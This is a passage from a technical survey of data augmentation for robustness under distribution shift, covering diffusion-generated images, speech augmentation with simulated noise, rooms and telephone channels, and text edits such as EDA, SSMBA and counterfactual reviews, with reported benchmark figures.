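Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023), in *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, automated the whole procedure in a method called ALIA:

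1. A captioning model describes each image.
2. A language model, GPT-4, condenses 200 of the captions into fewer than ten settings that do not depend on the class, such as "near a large body of water in the middle of a field".
3. Stable Diffusion, a model trained on images and captions from the web, edits the training photographs to match those settings.
4. Two filters remove failed edits.

Edits fail in three ways. The result may no longer show an animal at all, it may be almost identical to the original, or it may show the wrong species. The first filter uses CLIP, which can match images with text, to remove pictures that don't look like "a photo of a bird", for example. The second uses a classifier trained on the original photographs. If that classifier predicts class ŷ for an edited image x′, the filter removes the image when

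$$\mathrm{conf}(x',\hat y)\ge t_{\hat y},$$

where $t_{\hat y}$ is the classifier's average confidence on real training images of that class.

Suppose this threshold is 80% for both zebras and giraffes. The filter removes an edited zebra photograph that the classifier labels "zebra" with 90% confidence, because it probably adds little. It also removes one labeled "giraffe" with 90% confidence, because the edit has probably changed the animal. It would keep either image at 50% confidence. This filter can fail when the original data contain a shortcut. If the only animals shown among trees in the training data are giraffes, the classifier may confidently label a well-edited image of a zebra among trees "giraffe". The filter then removes the kind of image that would correct the mistake.

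Dunlap and colleagues trained a classifier on 6,000 wildlife photographs in seven classes and tested it on photographs from two locations absent from the training set. ALIA raised accuracy from 67.5% to 84.9%. Accuracy was between 73.0% and 77.6% with each of four alternatives, which were CutMix, RandAugment, images generated from text alone, and extra real photographs from locations outside the training set.

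The descriptions were based on photographs of the test locations without animals, which Dunlap and colleagues say may partly explain why the edits beat real images. ALIA was therefore closer to targeted augmentation than to preparation for an unknown place. The strength of the edits also mattered, since a run with weaker edits and looser adherence to the text reached only 76.1%.

When ALIA's descriptions come from the training images, they can only cover conditions that already occur in those images. ALIA can still create missing combinations, for example by placing a species photographed only by day into a night scene.

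Other results were mixed. Dunlap and colleagues began rerunning their experiments after someone pointed out a bug in how their program saved networks. In the new results, conventional augmentation beat ALIA on a dataset of 200 bird species. On Waterbirds, where the background misleadingly predicts the type of bird, *A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024) reports that ALIA improved class-balanced accuracy by 7% over other augmentations, but adding real images gave better overall accuracy.

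*Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) criticises ALIA for never revising its descriptions based on the generated images or the classifier's mistakes. The paper proposes a method that uses this feedback and reports better results than ALIA with less generated data.

### Networks trained only on generated images

A harder test of generated images is to train a network only on them. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) compared such networks with ones trained on real images, using ten simulated corruptions, five from ImageNet-C and five from the depth-aware set ImageNet-3DCC. The last column shows accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean images.

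| Network | Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Real | 80.1% | 53.0% | 66% |
| ResNet-50 | Generated | 42.9% | 14.4% | 34% |
| Vision transformer | Real | 76.8% | 53.6% | 70% |
| Vision transformer | Generated | 51.0% | 25.4% | 50% |
| CLIP | Real | 68.3% | 45.6% | 67% |
| CLIP | Generated | 55.1% | 23.5% | 43% |

The networks trained on generated images were less accurate to begin with and lost a larger share of their accuracy. Singh and colleagues suggest that real photographs already contain some noise, blur and compression, while generated images are too clean. They did not test this by adding such flaws to the generated images.

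The weakness may be narrower than the averages suggest. Singh and colleagues also tested SynCLR, which learned its features from 600 million generated images, after training a final layer on real ImageNet photographs. On the five ImageNet-C corruptions, it averaged 40.4%, compared with 50.4% for MoCo v3, which learned from real images. On the five depth-aware corruptions, SynCLR was slightly ahead, at 59.4% to 58.1%.

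Models trained on generated images also did fairly well in a test on real photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, such as an aeroplane in a forest. When two things about the scene were unusual, SynCLR, trained on generated images, kept 58% of its accuracy on ordinary scenes, while MoCo v3, trained on real ones, kept 45%. But SynCLR had trained on 500 times as many images, and CLIP did better when trained on real images (63%) than on generated ones (54%).

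Mixing in real images removed most of the weakness of training on generated images alone. Singh and colleagues compared versions of CLIP trained on 371 million images that were all real, all generated or a mixture. On 2D corruptions like those in ImageNet-C, the all-real and mixed versions both kept 52% of their accuracy on clean images, while the all-generated version kept 31%. The mixed version also had the lowest calibration error, at 11%, compared with 14% for the all-real version. Generated images could therefore replace some of the real ones without making CLIP less robust to these corruptions, but they did not make it more robust.

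The wording of the prompts also affected robustness. With 16 million generated images, a vision transformer kept 42% of its accuracy under corruption when the prompts were only class names, and 54% when they followed varied templates such as "high-quality photo of" the class. Prompts based on detailed captions gave the best clean accuracy but only 44% under corruption.

### Retrieving real images from the generator's training data

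Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images. Its generated images can't contain more information about the world than its training images did. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, therefore asked whether it would be better to search the collection for suitable real images and train on those instead of generated ones.

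The experiment fine-tuned two copies of a CLIP model, already trained on LAION-2B, for five recognition tasks. One copy was trained on images that Stable Diffusion generated for each class. The other was trained on LAION-2B images, chosen because the caption contained the class name or because CLIP scored the image or caption as similar to it. Both sets went through the same filter, which kept the 30% of images that best matched their label.

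With equal numbers of images, the retrieved images matched or beat the generated ones on every task. The difference was largest for recognising types of aircraft. With a final layer trained on the task's own images, accuracy was 64.9% without the extra training, 68.7% with 139,000 generated images and 82.7% with 139,000 retrieved ones. It took about 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 retrieved ones. On some other tasks, generated images lowered accuracy.

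Geng and colleagues ran two further experiments to find the cause. They passed the retrieved aircraft photographs through Stable Diffusion, which added its typical visual flaws but kept the contents roughly intact. Even slight alteration lowered accuracy, so these flaws are part of the cause. But moderately altered photographs were much better training data than fully generated images. The rest of the gap probably comes from mistakes in the contents, since generated pictures of an Airbus A320 often had the wrong number of engines or wheels. On ImageNet's broader classes, the visual flaws mattered less.

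Adding generated aircraft images to the full set of retrieved ones also lowered accuracy. This differs from the CLIP results of Singh and colleagues, where a mixture did as well as real images alone. The aircraft task depends on small details that Stable Diffusion often gets wrong, which may explain the difference.

Geng and colleagues name two situations in which generating images could still be worthwhile. The original images may be private or otherwise unavailable for retrieval. A generator may also be able to combine familiar things in ways that are rare or absent in its training data, and they suggest producing these "missing" images deliberately. The second situation matters most for natural shift, because someone preparing for rare conditions may find few real photographs to retrieve. They did not test it, and they left the comparison of robustness to future work.

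They also cite an exception from medicine, in which another team adapted Stable Diffusion with real medical images. A network trained on its output beat one trained on medical images retrieved from LAION. The generator had learned from specialised data in addition to the web collection, so this gain is consistent with the argument about information.

### Choosing among generated images

Generators tend to produce typical examples. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, tried to correct this by choosing more varied images after generation.

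The method first divides the real images of each class into two groups. An image is "typical" if it is the nearest neighbour of at least one other image, and "unusual" otherwise. Suppose four images lie at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line. Their nearest neighbours are the images at 1, 0, 1 and 3 respectively, so the images at 0, 1 and 3 are typical and the one at 7 is unusual.

The method then scores each generated image s against each real image f:

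$$S=(1-\alpha)\cos(s,f)-\alpha\cos(r-f,\;s-f).$$

All images are represented by their features. For an unusual image, r is its closest typical image, and for a typical one, r is the average of the typical group. The first term rewards resemblance to the real image. The second rewards generated images that lie on the far side of f from r, and so differ more from the typical examples. Liu and colleagues usually gave both terms equal weight, but resemblance mattered more with a weak generator, and variety became more important with better generators and more training images.

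In one ImageNet experiment, a network trained on real images alone scored 64.2%. Adding three million randomly chosen generated images raised the score to 73.5%, and choosing them with the new method raised it to 74.0%. Choosing the images that CLIP matched best with their labels gave 70.9%, worse than random choice. Liu and colleagues found that CLIP favours typical images, so filtering with it worsens the generator's bias.

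In the retrieval experiment, Geng and colleagues used CLIP to filter both the retrieved and the generated images. The filter may have hurt the generated set more if it had less variety to lose. But that can't easily explain the results on aircraft, where many generated images had visible mistakes.

Liu and colleagues also report that their networks did best on ImageNetV2, on sketches and on images of the CIFAR-10 classes gathered from varied sources, such as different search engines. They did not calculate effective robustness, so higher clean accuracy may explain these gains. The generators were also trained on the same kind of data as the classifiers' original training images. The experiments therefore support choosing varied images but do not show that a generator can supply a condition missing from the training data.

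### Generated driving scenes

Generated images are a natural fit for driving because dangerous conditions are hard to photograph and label. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) adapted Stable Diffusion to generate street scenes from a map of each pixel's class, which also serves as the label. They used only ordinary street scenes from Cityscapes for the adaptation, then added phrases such as "in snow" or "in india" to the prompts.

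They first used the generated scenes for testing. They ran forty segmentation models, all trained on Cityscapes, on both the generated scenes and real scenes from the same conditions. The table shows how strongly the models' scores on the generated scenes correlated with their scores on the real ones, for two versions of the generator.

| Condition | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL (larger) |
|---|---|---|
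| Night | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Rain | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Snow | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Fog | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| India | 0.71 | 0.93 |

For night scenes, scores on ordinary Cityscapes images correlated less than half as well with the real results. The generated scenes also seem to imitate some conditions better than simple corruptions do. Agnihotri and colleagues found that results under simulated fog and changed brightness poorly predicted results in real fog and at night, though the two studies tested different models.

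These correlations do not show that training on the scenes would raise accuracy, because a good test image may not be good training data. Loiseau and colleagues used the scenes to improve calibration through temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's raw scores by one number T before turning them into probabilities. A T above 1 lowers the network's confidence, but the class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

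Choosing T on the generated scenes, separately for each model and condition, improved calibration on real scenes for more than 90% of the models in each of the four weather and night conditions, and for 72.5% of them on scenes from India. Choosing T on real images from the new condition improved calibration more.

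## Does augmentation prepare speech recognition for new noise, rooms and channels?

A speech recording depends on the speaker, the background sounds, the room and the equipment. Software can imitate all of these with little computation, because sounds add together in the air and a room's echoes follow a known formula. Training on simulated noise and rooms has reduced errors on real recordings from distant microphones. Training on very large and varied collections of real speech seems to help even more. Studies from 2026 also report gains from augmentation, but mostly on simulated test audio.

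### Word error rate

Word error rate (WER) compares a system's transcript with the correct one. If the system replaces S words, leaves out D and adds I, and the correct transcript has N words, then

$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}.$$

Suppose someone says "please turn the lights off" and the system writes "please turn lights of". It has left out one word and replaced another, so the WER is 2/5, or 40%. The rate can exceed 100% if a system adds many words.

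Differences in formatting also count as errors. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* that standardising the text cut the WER by up to half on some test sets, often because it removed a quirk such as a space inside contractions. Error rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

### Adding noise and echoes

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise, in decibels:

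$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}.$$

At 0 decibels the two are equally powerful, and at 10 decibels the speech is ten times as powerful. To reach a chosen ratio, the program multiplies the noise n by a factor g before adding it to the speech s:

$$y=s+g\,n,\qquad g=\sqrt{\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}}\;10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/20}.$$

If the speech has power 1 and the noise has power 4, a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels requires multiplying the noise by g = 0.5 × 0.316, or about 0.158. The scaled noise then has power 0.158² × 4, or about 0.1, which is a tenth of the speech's power.

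Echoes require a room's impulse response, which is what a microphone in the room would record after one very short click. Each instant of speech sets off the same pattern of echoes, and the microphone records their sum. This operation is called convolution:

$$x_{\text{room}}[t]=\sum_k h[k]\,x[t-k].$$

Suppose the impulse response h is 1, 0, 0.5, meaning that an echo at half strength arrives two steps later. If the speech x is 4, 2, 0, 0, the microphone records 4, 2, 2, 1.

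### Speed perturbation and SpecAugment

Speed perturbation plays a recording slightly faster or slower. At 1.1 times the original speed, an 11-second clip lasts 10 seconds and a voice at 200 hertz rises to 220. Ko, Peddinti and colleagues (2015), in *Audio Augmentation for Speech Recognition*, trained on copies at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 times normal speed. This lowered the WER on telephone speech from 20.7% to 19.3%. Across four tasks, it removed about 4% of the errors on average. It hardly helped on distant speech (30.8% to 30.7%), where the training data already contained simulated echoes.

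SpecAugment (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2019) edits a recording's spectrogram instead of its waveform. It hides parts of the spectrogram, an idea taken from Cutout. In a typical setting, it hides up to 27 neighbouring frequency bands out of 80 and up to 100 consecutive time steps, usually about a second, and fills the gaps with the average value. It also stretches part of the recording in time, but removing this step raised the word error rate only from 10.0% to 10.1%, compared with 10.9% without time masks and 11.0% without frequency masks.

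| Edit | What it imitates |
|---|---|
| Added noise | Other sounds near the speaker |
| Convolution | Echoes in a room |
| Speed perturbation | Roughly, another speaker with a different pace and pitch |
| Time masks | Loosely, a brief loss of signal |
| Frequency masks | Loosely, a channel that loses some pitches |

SpecAugment's gains on familiar data are large. On the harder test set of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, it lowered one network's WER from 12.9% to 7.7%. Park and colleagues found that with augmentation the network fitted even its training data poorly, so larger networks and longer training lowered the WER further, to 6.8%.

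SpecAugment lowered the word error rate of a network trained on Switchboard telephone calls from 11.2% to 8.5% on Switchboard and from 21.6% to 16.1% on CallHome, a different set of calls with more foreign accents. It removed about a quarter of the errors on both, so the relative improvement was no larger on the less familiar calls. This is only a small hint about how augmentation affects recognition of unfamiliar speech. On bird recordings from new microphones, SpecAugment made results worse.

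### Do simulated rooms help in real ones?

Ko, Peddinti and colleagues (2017), in *A Study on Data Augmentation of Reverberant Speech for Robust Speech Recognition*, trained networks on 300 hours of telephone speech and tested them on ASpIRE, a set of real recordings made at a distance from the speaker. They compared 325 impulse responses measured in real rooms with ones computed for random rooms 10 to 30 metres long and wide. They also trained some networks with noises placed at particular points in the room, each with its own echoes. The table gives WER. All the networks, including the first, were also trained with speed perturbation.

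| Training audio | Real distant speech | Real telephone speech |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 56.3% | 15.4% |
| Clean + simulated rooms | 40.4% | 14.9% |
| Clean + measured rooms | 38.6% | 14.9% |
| Clean + simulated rooms and noise | 34.9% | 15.0% |
| Clean + measured rooms and noise | 34.7% | 15.1% |

Adding simulated room acoustics and noise to the training audio cut errors on distant speech by more than a third without harming recognition of telephone speech. The simulated room responses lack some of the late echoes of real rooms, but this made little difference once the training audio also contained noise.

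Augmentation still helped when there was more training speech. With about 1,700 hours of telephone speech, simulating rooms and noise in the training data lowered the word error rate on distant recordings from 40.9% to 27.0%.

Simulation also helped when the training data already included real distant speech. For meeting recordings, adding simulated distant copies of the headset audio to the training set lowered the WER for a single distant microphone from 45.2% to 42.6%.

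### Training on one corpus and testing on another

Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, trained the same type of network with SpecAugment on five public English collections, separately and together. The table gives WER on real recordings from four of the collections, without a separate language model. Common Voice consists of sentences volunteers read aloud on their own equipment.

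| Training data | Audiobooks | TED talks | Common Voice | Telephone calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 2.7% | 13.0% | 29.9% | 27.6% |
| TED talks | 12.4% | 7.9% | 36.7% | 23.6% |
| Common Voice | 36.3% | 47.0% | 15.4% | 46.9% |
| Telephone calls | 14.4% | 12.4% | 50.7% | 6.9% |
| All five collections | 2.5% | 5.7% | 13.2% | 5.8% |
| All five + noise and echoes | 2.6% | 5.8% | 13.3% | 6.3% |

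Networks trained on one collection did badly on most of the others, even with SpecAugment. Training on all five collections together solved much of this, but then none of the four test sets was new to the network. Further training with added noise and echoes slightly raised the word error rate on all four.

The added noise and echoes did help on recordings from outside the five collections. CHiME-6 contains conversations recorded by distant microphones in people's homes. The WER on CHiME-6 was 67.0% for the best network trained on one collection, 56.9% for the network trained on all five, and 51.7% for the network trained with noise and echoes. The last network had also trained for longer, which may explain part of its lead. A system trained on CHiME-6 itself reached 38.6% with the help of a language model.

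Adding noise and echoes to the training data helped less on social media videos, lowering WER from 22.4% to 21.5% on noisy videos and from 32.9% to 32.7% on the most difficult ones. Likhomanenko and colleagues then trained both networks further on real videos. The table shows the WER on the noisy videos.

| Real videos used for further training | Without noise and echoes | With noise and echoes |
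|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 21.5% |
| 10 minutes | 21.6% | 20.8% |
| 1 hour | 19.2% | 18.8% |
| 10 hours | 17.8% | 17.9% |
| 100 hours | 17.4% | 17.5% |

Ten hours of transcribed speech from the new conditions made the earlier augmentation unnecessary. Augmentation is therefore most useful when such recordings are scarce.

### Whisper: varied data instead of augmentation

OpenAI trained its Whisper models on 680,000 hours of web audio with existing transcripts. The original models used no augmentation, because Radford and colleagues expected the variety of speakers, rooms and equipment to make them robust. They compared a later version, Large V2, with wav2vec 2.0, a network trained on LibriSpeech. The two models made equally few errors on clean audiobooks. All the test recordings are real, and OpenAI did not train Whisper on the accompanying training sets.

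| Test recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper Large V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| TED talks | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Telephone calls | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| Meetings, distant microphone | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Conversations at home (CHiME-6) | 65.8% | 25.5% |

Whisper made about 55% fewer errors on average outside LibriSpeech, so it has high effective robustness. Large V2 trained with SpecAugment, and for longer than the original models, but the original models already had much of this robustness. The smallest original model, which had a word error rate of 6.7% on clean audiobooks, roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained network on the other test sets.

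Adding training data brought diminishing gains in English. A medium-sized model trained without augmentation had an average WER of 30.5% with 3,405 hours of audio, 14.4% with 13,621, 10.9% with 54,486 and 9.9% with the full set.

Recent models are also robust to moderate simulated noise. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) reports that adding Gaussian noise at 10 decibels to real recordings had little effect on overall word error rate, though strong simulated echoes raised it for some models. *Mind the Gap* (2026) attributes the robustness of a Whisper-based system to noise and echoes to its pretraining. In the same study, augmentation was crucial for Sortformer, which identifies who is speaking when.

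Augmentation can still help when developers adapt Whisper to a language with little training data. *Bridging the Language Gap* (2025) fine-tuned the smallest Whisper model on eight hours of Wolof. The word error rate was 28.3% without augmentation, 24.2% with edits to the spectrogram and 21.7% with edits to the waveform.

*Fine-tuning Whisper for Pashto ASR* (2026) reports an error rate of 27.1% with noise and speed changes and 34.4% without them, under the same training settings. But a run without augmentation reached 28.6% with a higher learning rate and other changed settings. The paper gives no augmented run at those settings, so the benefit of augmentation could be much smaller than seven points. The test recordings also came from the same collection as the training data, so the gain may have little to do with new noise or rooms.

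### Wav2Aug: one policy for many speech tasks

Like TrivialAugment for images, Wav2Aug is a random policy that needs no tuning for each new dataset. Dumoulin Bertucci and Ravanelli (2026), in *Wav2Aug*, tested hundreds of settings on three speech recognition tasks and then fixed the range of each edit. For every batch, the program picks two of six edits and applies them to the waveform:

- adding noise at 0 to 10 decibels
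- removing narrow frequency bands
- silencing short stretches
- changing the speed
- clipping loud peaks, as an overloaded microphone does
- swapping short pieces of the recording.

The table gives error rates on some of the ten new tasks. Each SpecAugment figure is the better of two standard settings.

| Task | No augmentation | SpecAugment | Wav2Aug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing English talks | 10.2% | 8.2% | 8.4% |
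| Transcribing German | 11.4% | 7.3% | 7.5% |
| Transcribing Arabic, with Whisper | 20.4% | 19.1% | 19.6% |
| Recognising spoken commands | 4.1% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Identifying the language | 20.6% | 16.8% | 15.6% |
| Detecting when someone speaks | 9.2% | 8.4% | 6.2% |

Wav2Aug roughly matched SpecAugment in speech recognition. On the five other kinds of task, it reduced errors by 12.8% on average. Using two differently edited copies of each recording in every batch helped further but required more computation.

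Augmentation removed over a third of the errors in German but only about 6% in Arabic, where the model was a pretrained Whisper. This fits the idea that Whisper has less to gain, although the languages and the amounts of training data also differ. Dumoulin Bertucci and Ravanelli tested the policy only on standard benchmarks, not on a new room, device or telephone network.

### Which simulated noise matters?

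*NOPE-HYPE* (Patel, Behera and Sharma, 2026) introduces a simulator that imitates the sound of places such as cafés and cars. It starts with random noise that has the same average strength at each frequency as a recording of the place. It then varies the loudness, adds short bursts such as clicks, mixes in snatches of speech and, optionally, adds echoes.

They used it to train two pretrained models, SeamlessM4T and Whisper, to translate spoken English into written Hindi. Each model trained on 50 hours of speech. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a reference (higher is better).

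| Training audio | SeamlessM4T | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 47.6 | 34.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 46.5 | 30.0 |
| Pink noise (stronger at low pitches) | 47.6 | 34.0 |
| Recorded noise from 12 places | 49.0 | 35.6 |
| Simulated noise | 49.0 | 35.5 |

Simulated noise worked as well as recorded noise, while Gaussian noise was worse than none. In further tests with SeamlessM4T on noisy audio, simulated background chatter raised the score from 46.5 to 47.9, but simulated echoes lowered it from 45.9 to 44.9. Patel and colleagues suggest that the simulated echoes did not match the test audio. This is compatible with the benefit Ko and colleagues found, because their test speech came from real rooms.

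The choice of place to simulate made little difference. Patel and colleagues tried nine simulator settings with noise modelled on a café, a laundry room and a car. The best WER on noisy audio was 43.6% for the café, 43.0% for the laundry room and 43.4% for the car, while the averages for the nine settings ranged from 43.5% to 45.6%. The results only partly support their conclusion that faster changes in loudness consistently help. Two of the three settings with the fastest changes ranked first and second, but the third ranked second to last. That setting also had much louder noise, so the experiment can't separate the effect of louder noise from that of faster changes.

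All the noisy test audio came from mixing speech and noise in software, even where the noise was a real recording. Such mixtures leave out the way people raise their voices in noisy places.

### Simulating telephone calls in Amharic

A telephone line changes speech in ways that added noise does not. Marilign, Molero and colleagues (2026), in *TeleASR-Amharic*, studied calls to Ethio Telecom, an Ethiopian telephone company, and designed software to imitate the damage they heard. For a poor 2G mobile connection, the program:

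1. removes pitches below 400 and above 2,500 hertz
2. evens out loud and quiet parts, then distorts the signal
3. adds heavy noise and a 50-hertz electrical hum
4. cuts the sound completely one to three times, for 50 to 200 milliseconds each.

Other versions imitate better lines or draw the settings at random. The calls contain private information, so Marilign and colleagues could not publish them as a test set. Instead, eight speakers recorded 30.6 hours of scripted customer-service dialogues in a studio, and the program altered these recordings.

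The best existing Amharic model had a WER of 40.6% on the unaltered dialogues, 49.3% on a simulated modern phone line and 79.4% on a simulated 2G line. OmniASR-LLM-7B, a large multilingual model, did better on the unaltered dialogues (31.6%) but much worse on the modern line (84.3%). Broad training therefore does not always make a model robust to a changed channel.

Marilign and colleagues then trained the Amharic model further on 1,115 hours of speech, with simulated damage in 10% of the recordings. WER on the 2G line fell from 79.4% to 60.7%. Adding training speech alone worked better than adding augmentation alone, and damaging 40% of the recordings worked less well than damaging 10%. On ordinary read speech, the only unaltered recordings from outside the studio, WER rose from 23.2% to 25.8%.

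Training used the same kind of simulated damage as the test, much like training on the corruptions in ImageNet-C. It is unknown how much of the gain would carry over to real calls.

Developers who can record their own calls can train on them alongside simulated ones. *Domain-Adaptive ASR for Telephony AI Agents* (2026) describes a training set that combines staff members' real calls to an automated telephone agent with clean recordings altered by software to sound like telephone speech.

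## Does augmentation prepare text models for new domains and wording?

Adding noise to a recording leaves its words unchanged, but few edits to written text are as safe. *EDA* (Wei and Zou, 2019) uses this sentence from a film review as an example: "A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life." Replacing "superior" with "inferior" turns praise into criticism, and deleting the word leaves no clear praise.

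Random word edits have mostly lowered accuracy on new domains. Rewriting text with a language model has helped a little more, usually by one or two points. Training on varied instructions makes large language models less sensitive to wording, but much of that sensitivity remains.

### Word edits and back-translation

EDA ("easy data augmentation") applies one of four random edits and keeps the label. Wei and Zou show how each edit changes the film-review sentence.

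| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace words with synonyms | A lamentable, superior human comedy played out on the backward road of life. |
| Insert a synonym somewhere | A sad, superior human comedy played out on funniness the back roads of life. |
| Swap two words | A sad, superior human comedy played out on roads back the of life. |
| Delete words | A sad, superior human out on the roads of life. |

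Easy data augmentation (EDA) alters training sentences by replacing words with synonyms or by randomly inserting, swapping or deleting words. In one example, all four altered versions of a sentence still sound favourable, though one replaces "back" with "backward", a synonym for the wrong sense of the word. Averaged over five classification tasks, EDA raised accuracy from 76.9% to 79.9% with 500 training examples, but only from 87.8% to 88.6% with the full training sets. Deleting as many as half of the words severely reduced accuracy.

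In *AEDA*, Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021) argue that deleting words removes information and so misleads the network. Their method only inserts random punctuation marks, and it beat EDA on all five of their datasets.

Back-translation translates a sentence into another language and back. "The film was dull" might become "The movie was boring". This changes the wording more naturally than random edits do, but it depends on good translation software.

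### SSMBA: corrupting a sentence and rebuilding it

Ng, Cho and Ghassemi (2020), in *SSMBA*, let a language model choose the new words. Their program damages a sentence x with a corruption function q, then repairs it with a reconstruction function r:

$$x'\sim q(x'\mid x),\qquad \hat x\sim r(\hat x\mid x').$$

For reviews and sentence pairs, it works as follows:

1. It picks a share of the words at random, for example 45%. It blanks out 80% of these, replaces 10% with random words and leaves 10% alone.
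2. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that learned to fill in missing words, proposes words for these positions. The program draws from its predicted probabilities instead of always taking the likeliest word.
3. The new sentence keeps the old label or gets one from a classifier trained on the original data.
4. The program repeats this until it has five new versions of each example.

The third step matters because RoBERTa is not given the label. If the program blanks out "friendly" in "The staff were friendly", RoBERTa may fill in "rude". In one test, labels from a classifier worked better than the original labels once the classifier was accurate enough.

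Ng and colleagues trained networks on one domain at a time and tested them on others. The reviews covered different types of products, restaurants and films. In the inference task, a network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The domains for this task are genres of speech and writing. The table gives accuracy on new domains.

| Augmentation | Reviews, recurrent network | Reviews, convolutional network | Inference, RoBERTa |
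|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 67.6% | 80.6% |
| EDA | 63.6% | 65.7% | 80.3% |
| Back-translation | 66.5% | 67.9% | 81.0% |
| SSMBA | 67.3% | 68.3% | 82.4% |

SSMBA did best in all three columns, while EDA was worse than no augmentation. SSMBA raised accuracy by 1.1, 0.7 and 1.8 points on new domains and by 0.8, 0.4 and 1.4 points on familiar ones, so most of the benefit looks like a general improvement, with only a little extra robustness.

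The effect of augmentation on translation depended on the shift. A German–Romansh system improved from 12.2 to 14.7 BLEU on blog posts, a kind of text absent from its training data. A German–English system trained on medical texts improved only from 10.2 to 10.7 on legal texts, film subtitles and other distant domains, and its score on medical texts fell from 57.0 to 54.9.

### Generic edits and pretrained models

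Wei and Zou suspected that EDA would add little to networks already pretrained on large amounts of text. Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020), in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, tested this on six datasets. The table shows how much the better of EDA and back-translation changed accuracy on average, in percentage points. The first two rows are Wei and Zou's results for EDA on a partly different set of tasks.

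| Network | 500 training examples | Full training set |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, not pretrained | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Convolutional, not pretrained | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| BERT | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| XLNet | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| RoBERTa | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The gains nearly vanished for XLNet and RoBERTa, which were pretrained on more text than BERT. This happened even though the augmented networks together had twice as many tuning runs as the others.

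Longpre and colleagues suggest that pretraining already supplies the variety that augmentation is meant to add. They looked at film reviews that RoBERTa classified correctly without augmentation but a recurrent network classified correctly only with it. A hundred of these reviews contained 206 rare words, compared with about 116 in a random hundred.

These tests all used familiar domains. Longpre and colleagues think augmentation might still help on a new domain if the pretraining text hardly covered it. SSMBA's gain on the inference task doesn't quite fit this view, because RoBERTa was both the model being trained and the model that rewrote the sentences, so the new wording came from what it had already learned in pretraining.

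### Artificial typing errors and real ones

Spelling errors seem easier to simulate than a new genre. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested whether training on artificial errors protects a translation system against real ones. They collected real errors from sources such as Wikipedia's edit histories and language learners' essays, then put them into transcripts of talks wherever a word had a recorded misspelling. This changed about 40% of the words in the German test set.

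Their artificial errors included replacing one letter in each word with the letter on a neighbouring key and scrambling all of a word's letters. The table gives BLEU scores for German-to-English translation.

| Training text | Clean test | Keyboard errors | Scrambled words | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 14.0 |
| Keyboard errors | 32.9 | 33.3 | 1.2 | 13.9 |
| Keyboard errors and scrambling | 32.0 | 31.2 | 31.6 | 15.6 |
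| Real errors | 25.8 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 34.6 |
| All three | 31.3 | 29.8 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

Training on artificial errors almost solved the artificial tests but barely helped with real errors, and the results for French and Czech were similar. Likewise, training on one image distortion often fails to help with another. The score of 34.6 may overstate the benefit of training on real errors, because the training and test misspellings came from the same list.

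Belinkov and Bisk's artificial errors did not imitate two common kinds of real German error. Of about 40 real errors they examined, roughly 34% came from how words sound, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% were missing letters.

Training on artificial errors helps more when they imitate real errors better. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that a broader mixture of artificial errors recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU score lost to real errors. The second most useful error type in the mixture was inserted letters, which Belinkov and Bisk had not simulated. However, the same training had no clear effect on MTNT, a collection of noisy online comments. Such comments also contain slang and unusual grammar, which changing letters does not imitate.

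### Counterfactual augmentation

Counterfactual augmentation edits a text to reverse its label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to make positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, without unnecessary changes. One editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and raised a rating from 3 stars to 8.

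Adding copies of reviews edited to reverse their labels breaks spurious links between the labels and words the editors leave alone. Suppose "horror" appears in 100 reviews, 80 of them negative. The edited copies add 80 positive and 20 negative reviews containing the same word. The combined set has 100 of each, so "horror" no longer predicts the label.

Kaushik and colleagues compared models trained on 3,400 ordinary reviews with models trained on the same number of reviews, half ordinary and half edited. The table shows their accuracy on other kinds of text.

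| Test data | Recurrent network: ordinary | with edited reviews | BERT: ordinary | with edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | 65.9% | 82.7% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter | 55.3% | 68.7% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp | 78.0% | 86.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

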